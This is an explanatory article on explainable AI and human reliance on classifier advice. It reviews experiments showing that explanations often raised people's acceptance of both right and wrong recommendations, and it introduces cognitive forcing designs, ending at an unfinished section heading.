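# From explaining AI recommendations to supporting human judgement: appropriate reliance, cognitive forcing and evaluative AI

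## What explanations were expected to do for people who decide with AI advice

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field of computer science that looks for ways to show people why an AI system gave the output it did. Much of the work concerns AI-assisted decisions, in which a person sees an AI system's output and makes the final choice. The system is typically a classifier, a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. In the late 2010s, researchers expected explanations to help the person tell good advice from bad. Experiments from 2020 on mostly contradicted that expectation, and researchers have since been working out what decision support should do instead.

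*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples of people deciding with AI advice: doctors planning care with software that predicts which patients will return to hospital, and judges deciding on bail with software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The doctor and the judge stay accountable for the outcome, which is one reason to leave the decision to them. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) adds that experts may know things the classifier does not. Because a classifier makes probabilistic predictions and will get some cases wrong, the expert has to know in each case whether to follow it.

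### One loan application, several kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank's classifier recommends refusing a loan, and a loan officer has to make the decision. An explanation here is information on the officer's screen about why the system gave this output for this applicant. Researchers call this a local explanation. A global explanation describes how the whole model behaves, which regulators and bank executives tend to want. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar bank example to group explanation methods by who needs them.

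Feature attribution lists the inputs that counted most, with a weight and a direction for each. For the refused applicant, low income and a short credit record might count towards refusal and a steady job against it. If the case were a photograph of a skin lesion, the same kind of method would mark the parts of the picture that moved the output. One widely used method is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME treats the classifier as a black box. It makes many altered copies of the case by switching features off (deleting words from a text, greying out patches of an image), runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple model to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. In symbols, the explanation of a case $x$ is the simple model $g$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

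$$D_x(f, g) + C(g)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $g$ comes from a family of simple models (usually weighted sums of a few features), $D_x$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on cases near $x$, and $C$ penalises complexity, because nobody can take in hundreds of weights. But Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that where the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful explanation this simple.

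Explanation by example shows other cases. In a scenario from Arya and colleagues, a loan officer checks an applicant's approval by looking at similar applicants who also got loans. A doctor might similarly look at known cases with the same diagnosis.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, also use a loan as an example: the bank refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved the loan at £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though they thought it was often more useful to give several different changes than only the smallest, since some things about a person cannot change. Contrastive explanation is closely related. Tim Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), drew on philosophy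 and psychology to argue that people who ask why something happened are asking "Why P rather than Q?", where P, the fact, is what happened and Q, the foil, is what they had expected. An applicant who asks why the bank refused the loan usually means "rather than approved it", so the answer looks much like a counterfactual.

Wachter and colleagues wrote for the applicant, who may want to understand a refusal, contest it or do better next time. European data protection law and American credit law both require lenders to give applicants some account of such decisions, and Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied how people judged the justice of automated decisions under different styles of explanation. The loan officer instead needs to know whether the classifier's threshold is right for this applicant, and the £45,000 figure shows only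 where that threshold is.

### The argument that explanations would expose bad advice

Ribeiro and colleagues hoped that explanations would let people use their own knowledge to judge a prediction. In their medical example, a classifier predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME marks sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. They argued that the doctor, who already knows a good deal about flu, can accept or reject the prediction after seeing the reasons for it. Bansal and colleagues later described the same hope, that the person would grow sceptical when the explanation did not "make sense".

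Spelled out, the argument needs five things to hold.

1. The person reads the explanation and thinks about it.
2. The explanation is faithful, meaning that the reasons on the screen are the ones that drove the output.
3. Wrong outputs come with reasons that look wrong, and right outputs with reasons that look right.
4. The person knows enough about the subject to see the difference.
5. The person acts on it, dropping the wrong advice and keeping the right.

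Faithfulness to the model is partly an engineering matter, but it also affects the reader. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) raises the possibility that an explanation looks implausible only because it fits the model badly. A loan officer who sees a strange reason therefore cannot tell whether the classifier used it or the explanation misdescribes the classifier.

The expectation that explanations would help people catch AI errors depends mostly on wrong outputs having reasons that look wrong, though, and the LIME paper itself contains a counterexample. Ribeiro and colleagues ran an image classifier on a picture with an acoustic guitar in it. The top prediction was "electric guitar", and the explanation highlighted the fretboard. They wrote that such an explanation "enhances trust in the classifier (even if the top predicted class is wrong)", because the classifier was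 not behaving unreasonably. That is a fair comment on the classifier, but for someone who has to decide what kind of guitar it is, the explanation made a wrong output more believable.

Zhang and colleagues describe a somewhat different way to reach the same goal. When a classifier has low confidence, perhaps no single feature contributes much to its prediction, so the explanation looks inconclusive and puts the reader on guard. This could work for readers with no expertise in loans or flu, but it wouldn't help them catch errors that the classifier makes with high confidence.

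The early evidence for the argument was weaker than it looked. Ribeiro and colleagues used simulated users to test whether explanations help with individual predictions. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and assumed that users could identify those features and would discount them. LIME did better than the rival methods under this assumption, but the experiment compared only the explanations and did not test how people would use them.

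They ran experiments with real people on whether to trust a model as a whole. In one, workers recruited online compared two text classifiers. One classifier scored higher on the original test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). When shown explanations, most workers picked the one that generalised better. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, 10 trusted it after seeing ten of its predictions, and 3 still did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

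The wolf experiment is good evidence that explanations can reveal a broken model to people who know what to look for, but deciding whether to accept a particular piece of advice is a different task. Eight of the classifier's ten predictions were correct, so a student who rightly distrusted it would still have done badly by rejecting all ten of its answers. In January 2020 Zhang and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had tested whether local explanations help people judge when to trust a prediction in AI-assisted decisions. When researchers did test this, explanations often made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong, as Bansal and colleagues found.

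### Calibrated trust, from autopilots to DARPA

The aim behind the argument is older than XAI. It comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, particularly research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave that research two of its standard terms. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, often because of frequent false alarms.

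In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See linked trust to both relying too much on automation and relying too little on it. In their examples of too much reliance, the pilots of an Airbus A320 did not take over from the autopilot even as it crashed the plane, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In their example of too little, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, since a person may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on.

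Researchers wanted people's trust to match the machine's capability, a match they called calibration. They used two more terms to describe how fine the match is. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the system as a whole. AI-assisted decisions need the finer match. A loan officer who correctly believes that a classifier is right about four times in five has well-calibrated trust in the system but still doesn't know which of its recommendations to reject.

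Lee and See's advice to designers begins "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They also recommend showing operators how the automation works through intermediate results they can follow, which is close to a specification for explainable AI, a dozen years early. A less noticed warning in their review is that trust often depends on surface features of a display that have no obvious link to what the system can do. In a 1999 study by Ockerman, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

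The vocabulary entered AI research through DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Halfway through, Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, described its goal as AI systems that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". One of their examples is an intelligence analyst whose software flags items in masses of data. Many are false alarms, and the analyst has to decide which to pursue. In the diagram of the programme's concept, the user of a future system can say "I know when to trust you".

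Gunning and Aha wrote that only experiments with people could establish whether an explanation works. DARPA planned to have people do the same tasks with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with an ordinary unexplained system as a control. The measures included users' satisfaction, how well they understood the system, how well they did the task and whether their trust was appropriate. A person can be pleased with an explanation, and even understand the system better because of it, without making better decisions.

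### Two kinds of error in a hundred cases

Explanations were supposed to prevent errors that arise from two tendencies older research had found in how people respond to machines. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output because it comes from a machine, even against contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. Zhang and colleagues describe it as losing trust in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, while Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes it as rejecting advice that one would have taken from a human. Because the two tendencies call for opposite remedies, a measure that only raises or only lowers trust will reduce one error while increasing the other.

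People who decide with AI advice can make two errors of behaviour: overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance, which is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It depends on discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, which is different from how often a person accepts advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone who accepts every recommendation from an accurate system will mostly decide correctly without relying on it appropriately.

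The difference is easier to see in an invented example where a loan officer and a classifier each answer yes or no to the same 100 applications.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Person alone wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Alone, the officer gets 70 applications right and the classifier gets 80. They disagree on 30, and the classifier is right on 20 of those. An officer who always picked the better of the two answers would get 90 right. On the last 10, both give the same wrong answer, so choosing between them can't help, although an odd-looking explanation might in principle make the officer reconsider those too.

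Now suppose that the officer cannot discriminate at all, and in disagreements simply accepts the advice with probability $p$, whether it is right or wrong. The expected score is

$$60 + 20p + 10(1-p) = 70 + 10p$$

which runs from 70 for an officer who never gives way to 80 for one who always does. Anything that makes the officer more compliant therefore raises accuracy here, and none of it can take the pair past 80. Zhang and colleagues had this kind of objection to an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%. Explanations improved people's accuracy, but they also raised acceptance of the AI's wrong answers.

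Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone, which in the example means more than 80. To achieve this, the officer has to reject more of the classifier's bad recommendations than good ones. Rejecting 6 of the 10 bad recommendations and 2 of the 20 good ones gives 84. Rejecting 6 bad and 6 good gives 80, the same as if the officer had never looked at the applications.

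The room for improvement depends on the person as much as on the explanation. In 10 cases, only the officer is right, because the officer knows or notices something that the classifier misses. If the officer also made all of the classifier's errors, there would be no such cases, and even a perfect choice between the two answers would do no better than the classifier alone.

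## The experiments of 2020 and 2021: explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong advice alike

By 2020, a fair amount of evidence seemed to show that explanations help. In studies of fake hotel reviews, loan defaults, medical risks and quiz questions, people who saw an AI system's advice along with explanations did better than people working alone. Bansal and colleagues re-read these studies and added the AI's performance by itself to the comparison. In every study, the AI alone had done better than the people it advised.

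| Task | Measure | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (2019) | accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Fake hotel reviews (2020) | accuracy | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Income above $50,000 or not | accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Fat content of a meal | accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Risk of low blood oxygen | AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
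| Loan defaults | score with people at 0 and AI at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.682 |
| House prices | average error | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake reviews, the AI's help raised people's accuracy from roughly chance to 74.6%, but the AI alone was more accurate. The quiz study reported that its AI outperformed top trivia players but gave no exact figure. Bansal and colleagues found one possible exception, a 2005 study of book recommendations by Bilgic and Mooney, but it had not compared its explanations with a simple alternative such as showing the book's title. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) cites twelve papers, including several of the same ones, for the same pattern, in which people improve with an AI's help but seldom do better than the AI.

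As with the loan officer, a gain from explanations may then come only from people following the AI's advice more often. A very strong AI probably also makes few mistakes that a weak human partner would catch.

### Three tasks on which people and the AI were equally good

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as ordinary people, and ran them with 1,626 online workers. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether a beer or book review was mostly positive or mostly negative. In the third, they answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was correct on 84% of the 50 beer reviews and 84% of the 50 book reviews, while people working alone in pilot studies had scored 87% and 85%. On the 20 LSAT questions, the AI scored 65% and people 67%.

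The pay discouraged workers from copying the AI's answers. In the review tasks, they earned five cents for each correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for a score above 90% or a dollar for one above 95%. Someone who always agreed with the AI would have scored 84% and missed the bonus. After each answer, workers learned whether they had been right.

For each task, one group worked alone and another saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, its estimate of the probability that the recommendation was correct. The remaining groups saw the recommendation, the score and one of these explanations:

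- **Top class:** highlights on the words that counted most towards the recommended answer.
- **Two classes:** the same, plus highlights in another colour on the words that counted towards the runner-up.
- **Adaptive:** two classes when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, and only the top class otherwise.
- **Expert-written adaptive:** the same scheme, with phrases that one of the researchers had picked out by hand.

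LIME produced the machine-made highlights. No automatic method gave reasonable explanations for the LSAT, so one of the researchers condensed a preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same tone.

Bansal and colleagues based the adaptive version on a pilot with beer reviews. In the pilot, explaining only the top class helped slightly when the classifier was right and hurt when it was wrong, and explaining both classes reduced the harm. Since classifiers tend to make mistakes when their confidence is low, the team hoped to get the benefit of each display by explaining only the top class when confidence was high and both classes when it was low. They set the threshold at the AI's median confidence, about 89% in both review tasks.

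### Accuracy stayed the same because gains and losses cancelled

Every group with AI help achieved complementary performance, meaning that it did better on average than both the AI and unassisted people. On beer reviews, accuracy was 82% for unassisted people, 84% for the AI, and 89% for people who saw the AI's recommendations with confidence scores. The same help raised accuracy by 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on the LSAT, relative to the accuracy of unassisted people.

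Explanations added nothing measurable to this. With top-class explanations, the beer score was 88%. None of the differences between displays was statistically significant, which by convention requires a p value below .05. The p value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the displays were equally good.

| Comparison | Beer | Books | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class against confidence alone | p = .24 | p = .22 | p = .64 |
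| Top class against two classes | p = .40 | p = .42 | p = .68 |
| Adaptive against confidence alone | p = .31 | p = .28 | p = .87 |
| Adaptive, expert-written against machine-made | p = .19 | p = .43 | not tested |

But the averages don't show how explanations changed people's behaviour. People who saw top-class explanations did better than people who saw only the confidence score when the AI was right, but worse on beer reviews and the LSAT when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

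Why these effects cancel is a matter of arithmetic. Let $\Delta_R$ be the change in people's accuracy on cases where the AI is right and $\Delta_W$ the change where it is wrong. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, the change in overall accuracy is

$$\Delta = 0.84\,\Delta_R + 0.16\,\Delta_W$$

In a set of 50 reviews, the AI was right on 42 and wrong on 8. If an explanation persuades someone to accept one more right recommendation and one more wrong one, their total score stays the same, but their accuracy rises by 2.4 percentage points on right advice and falls by 12.5 on wrong advice. Overall accuracy can therefore look flat while people become much worse at catching the AI's errors. People also had limited room to improve on right advice, because they could already judge most of these reviews correctly unaided.

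The evidence for overreliance here is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Everyone doing a task saw the same items, so the results for wrong advice rest on eight beer reviews, eight book reviews and seven LSAT questions. Bansal and colleagues reported the separate results for right and wrong advice as averages with confidence intervals, without the tests they ran on overall accuracy. The LSAT result also partly reflects the design, since a capable writer had in effect been asked to make each wrong option sound right. On book reviews, explanations for the AI's top class raised accuracy when the AI was wrong, by 5% over showing its confidence alone. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on that task without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw these mistakes in the feedback and learned to discount the AI. In the book group, 30% said they mostly ignored it,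 compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the LSAT.

### What a confidence score already told people

The confidence score was a demanding baseline for the explanations. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI's confidence was above the threshold for 25, and only one of those recommendations was wrong. The other seven errors were among the 25 reviews below the threshold. Participants who paid attention to the score therefore knew where to look for nearly all the errors. An explanation could add to this only by helping them tell which seven of the 25 low-confidence recommendations were wrong, or notice the one high-confidence error.

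Some participants worked out this use of the score for themselves. Of the 90 who mentioned confidence when describing their strategy, 24 had a cut-off, such as accepting the AI's answer when its confidence was above 85%. Participants mentioned the score about as often whether or not they saw explanations. Of the 138 who said they used the explanations, only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, as the designers had intended, while 29 said they used them to skim the text faster.

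Developers can't always count on such a good confidence score. The language model used for the review tasks produced unreliable scores, which Bansal and colleagues had to correct before use. Explanations might help more when the score is badly calibrated or missing, but the experiment didn't test this, because every group that saw an explanation also saw a corrected score.

With adaptive explanations, people agreed with the AI less often on low-confidence items than they did with top-class explanations, as Bansal and colleagues had wanted. That didn't make the team more accurate, perhaps because the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews below the confidence threshold, so a general increase in suspicion put more good advice at risk than bad. People needed a way to tell the seven errors from the other 18, and a second set of highlights apparently didn't provide one.

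Better explanations did not fix this problem either. When people judged beer reviews with an AI's help, 70% of those who saw expert-written explanations found the help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the explanations did not lead to better decisions.

### Better-timed trust without better decisions

Zhang and colleagues had already compared confidence scores with explanations in the income study listed in the table of earlier work. Their 72 online workers guessed whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, based on eight attributes such as age, occupation and marital status. Because the workers lacked expertise, the screen also showed, for each attribute, how many in ten people with the same value earned more than that amount. After 20 practice cases with feedback, each worker did 40 more, guessing first and then choosing between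 that guess and the AI's.

The researchers drew the 40 cases evenly from five bands of AI confidence between 50% and 100%, which gave workers an unusually large share of cases where the AI was unsure. This sampling also lowered the AI's accuracy to 75%, compared with 65% for the workers alone. Some workers saw the confidence score as a frequency ("correct N times out of 10"). Some had to decide whether to hand a case over to the AI without seeing its answer.

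Workers who saw the AI's confidence switched to its recommendation much more often than other workers when confidence was above 80%, but hardly more often when it was lower. Workers who didn't see it switched at about the same rate throughout. This is what theories of calibrated trust would predict, yet seeing the confidence did not make final decisions more accurate. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, and workers alone did worse than the AI at every level of confidence, so those who rejected a doubtful recommendation fell back on a guess that was no better. When the AI was confident, workers seldom disagreed with it, so better-calibrated trust could improve little. Telling some workers that they could see marital status but the AI could not made no significant difference.

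To test explanations, Zhang and colleagues recruited nine more people and showed them a bar chart of how much each attribute contributed to the prediction. When the AI was unsure, the bars for high and low income should nearly balance. But how often these nine people switched did not vary with the AI's confidence, and they switched about as often as people who had seen only the prediction (p = .66). Their accuracy was, if anything, slightly lower. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people checked whether the top reasons were sensible instead of adding up the bars, and marital status was a sensible top reason whether or not the AI was confident.

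This experiment had only nine people in each group, so it could have detected only a large effect of explanations. It is much better evidence about confidence scores, and about how little it helps people to trust the AI at the right times when they have no knowledge to add to the AI's.

### A transparent model and an apartment with three bathrooms

Another way to explain a prediction is to use a model simple enough to show in full. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online participants and hypotheses registered in advance. People estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either those fixed numbers or only the predicted price.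 Everyone got the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the display.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. This caused little error on ordinary apartments. To create a large error, the researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. Anyone who could see that the model added $350,000 per bathroom had the information needed to spot the problem.

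In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the two-feature model in full were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see how the model worked corrected its inflated price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened with 750 new participants after the researchers cut all prices to a tenth, to rule out unfamiliarity with New York prices. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, whose sale price was known, people with no model gave the best estimates, followed by people with a black box and then people with a transparent model.

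The third experiment gave a different result. Here 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. Transparency no longer made a difference to how well they corrected the large errors. This design also let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance to it:

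$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

where $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $u_2$ the final one and $m$ the model's prediction. It too was about the same for the simple transparent model and the complicated black box.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of coefficients had kept people from noticing how odd the apartment was. In the last experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a message saying that this apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Transparency again made people worse at correcting the model's error when they did not see the message. Those who saw it corrected more, and the difference between the displays was no longer significant.

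These experiments showed people a whole model and tested them on a few deliberately unusual apartments, so the results don't apply directly to explanations that highlight words in a review. They do contradict the plausible idea that people who understand a model better will be better at catching its mistakes.

### Clinicians choosing antidepressants

Results from online workers judging beer reviews may not hold for doctors. For *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues recruited 220 American clinicians who prescribed antidepressants, 195 of them in psychiatry, and asked them to choose a drug for each patient in a set of short vignettes. Five senior specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice. Each clinician's score was the average rating of the drugs they picked.

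Each clinician handled five cases without advice and twelve with it. The researchers made up the advice to control its errors, and gave two right recommendations for every wrong one. Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others came with a placebo explanation (a statement that the advice drew on the patient's diagnostic codes), four features of the patient's history, or prescribing rules of thumb written by specialists, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone who can't sleep.

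The clinicians scored 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it. If they had always taken the top recommendation, they would have scored 0.667. They mostly did not follow right advice, and it raised their score only to 0.384, which was not a significant improvement. Wrong advice significantly lowered their score, to 0.299.

| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
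| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest, 0.262, when they received wrong advice with feature explanations, the most common kind in explainable AI. This was significantly lower than the 0.357 they scored with no advice, but not significantly lower than the 0.298 they scored with wrong advice and no explanation. Jacobs and colleagues therefore have good evidence that explanations failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice, but only weak evidence that feature explanations made the damage worse.

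The clinicians had some reason to be wary, because the researchers labelled every recommendation as the work of a different model to stop them forming a view of the system's overall accuracy. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. The latter group's scepticism didn't help them, since scores fell as familiarity rose.

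### How far the results reach

In these experiments, explanations did not reliably improve accuracy over a recommendation with a confidence score, and usually not over a bare recommendation either. There is weaker evidence that explanations can make people accept more wrong advice. This happened on two of the three tasks in the study by Bansal and colleagues, in Lai and Tan's work on fake reviews, and with transparent models in three of the four apartment experiments.

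Explanations did not raise acceptance in every experiment. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, had 300 online workers predict either people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. A third worked alone, a third saw an AI prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a short rule stating which inputs were enough to determine it, whatever the others were. On incomes, AI predictions improved people's accuracy and the rules added no significant improvement. On reoffending, neither helped. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart, but the rules didn't improve that ability or make people more likely to follow the AI. Of the 200 people with AI help, 14 did better than the AI, and ten of those had seen no explanation. Alufaisan and colleagues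 point out that without the group that saw only predictions, they would have credited explanations with a gain that came from the AI's predictions.

The most obvious objection is that nearly all of this evidence comes from crowd workers doing small tasks for small payments. Some participants were clinicians, which partly answers the objection, but their patients were hypothetical. Nobody in these studies faced the real consequences of a bad decision. Such consequences might make people read explanations more carefully, while real workloads might make them read less carefully, and these experiments don't show which effect would be stronger. The simplicity of the tasks alone doesn't seem to explain the results, because explanations also failed to help with LSAT questions, which took people about a minute each, compared with 17 seconds for a review.

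A more serious worry is that the explanations were poor. Highlighted words are a crude form of explanation. In the beer pilot they came from the weights of a simple linear classifier, and participants were confused when the highlights didn't seem to match what the classifier did. However, hand-picked phrases did no better than machine-picked ones, though both were pieces of text that supported an answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) lists experiments that show how narrow the range of explanations was. In study after study, on pretrial detention, lending, income, reoffending and fake reviews, the explanation was some form of feature importance. We can learn a lot from the null results about that kind of explanation, but much less about others.

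Explanations still did not improve accuracy in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after then seeing its explanation, although they knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues wrote that earlier studies had not consistently shown a benefit from explanations but had suggested that they can increase overreliance.

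### Experiments in which explanations helped

Explanations improved people's decisions in the meal study listed in the table of earlier work, although the study is usually counted among the disappointments because people with the AI's help did not beat the AI. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether the fat content was above a certain percentage. People who saw a simulated AI's recommendation with an explanation were right 74% of the time, against 68% for those who saw only the recommendation (p = .02). The group without explanations had just 19 members and saw no confidence scores, so it was easier for explanations to show a benefit here than in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated the meal experiment and got the same main results.

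The kind of explanation mattered most when the AI was wrong. Each person in the main group saw two kinds: a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised, and four photographs of meals it considered similar. People did about equally well with either kind when the advice was right, but when it was wrong they were correct 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the ingredients. In one case the simulated AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the photographs made the mistake visible.

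People nevertheless trusted the ingredient lists more and preferred them, so a designer who relied on a user survey would have picked the display that left people worse at catching errors.

Whether an explanation helps may also depend on how much people know about the subject. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared four kinds of explanation on two tasks. 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and 561 predicted which trees covered a patch of forest. In a pilot, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first task. Each person made a prediction, saw the model's, and then made a final decision. Wang and Yin judged the explanations by whether they improved people's understanding of the model, awareness of its uncertainty and calibration of trust in it. On the more familiar task, showing how much each feature contributed met more of these goals than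 the other kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals, supposedly closest to how people explain things to each other, did not seem to improve calibration. On the forest task, many explanations met none of the goals. Miller lists further exceptions to the generally poor record of explanations, from Madumal and colleagues (2020), van der Waa and colleagues (2021) and Leichtmann and colleagues (2022).

Buçinca and colleagues also had 11 people do the meal task in the laboratory while thinking aloud. Most of them preferred the photographs, whereas people doing the same task online had said the reverse. The laboratory group's preferences matched those of people in another version of the experiment, who had to guess the AI's answer from its explanation and so had to study it. The researchers suspected that thinking aloud had made the 11 engage with explanations that the online participants could skim.

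## From 2021: interfaces that make people think before they accept advice

If thinking aloud can make people study explanations they would otherwise skim, an interface might do the same. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argued that explanations had failed because designers assumed people would analyse each one. Analysis takes effort, which people tend to avoid. Buçinca and her co-authors thought that people instead form a general rule about how competent the AI is and when to follow it. Explanations can make the AI look more competent, whatever they contain. Someone who applies such a rule will then accept more right advice and more wrong advice, which is roughly what the earlier experiments had found.

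The diagnosis draws on dual-process theory, a psychological theory best known from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). The theory distinguishes fast, automatic thinking that relies on shortcuts (System 1) from slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2). People use shortcuts most of the time, usually with good results, and reason deliberately only when something prompts them to. The shortcuts also produce predictable errors, even in experts.

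The remedy, cognitive forcing, came from medicine. Diagnostic errors often happen because doctors put information together badly, even though they have the knowledge they need. Medical schools can warn students about common biases, but a doctor may not remember the warning when diagnosing a patient. A cognitive forcing function intervenes during the decision. It can be a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out", or a requirement to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. According to Buçinca and colleagues, studies in clinics had found such interventions more effective than teaching.

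### Three ways to hold back the advice

Participants in the experiment saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing each from about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to detect that ingredient and suggested removing one that was low in carbohydrates.

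Participants with plain explanations immediately saw the ingredients the AI had recognised and its four best replacements, with figures for carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. Some also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The forcing designs gave the same suggestions and explanations but changed when people saw them:

- **On demand:** the advice appeared only if the person clicked a button.
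- **Own answer first:** the person decided alone, then saw the advice and could revise.
- **Wait:** a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.

The researchers expected the button to work because people who ask for advice may pay more attention to it. They hoped people who had already answered would be curious about why the AI disagreed, and that people who had to wait would form a guess to test against the advice.

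The analysis covered 199 online workers, after the researchers excluded another 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each worker saw two designs, with 12 scored meals per design, and the advice was wrong for three of the 12. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the results below combine them.

| | No AI | Plain explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
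| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Also chose it when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often, from 1 to 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

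Forcing cut acceptance of the wrong ingredient from 64% to 48% (p = .003). But even with forcing, people who saw wrong advice did much worse than people without AI. Forcing did not improve overall performance over plain explanations, although the researchers had predicted it would. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 75% of the time, well above the average for any group. Following the AI was therefore a good general rule for these participants, at least if they only wanted a high score.

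### The lost good advice

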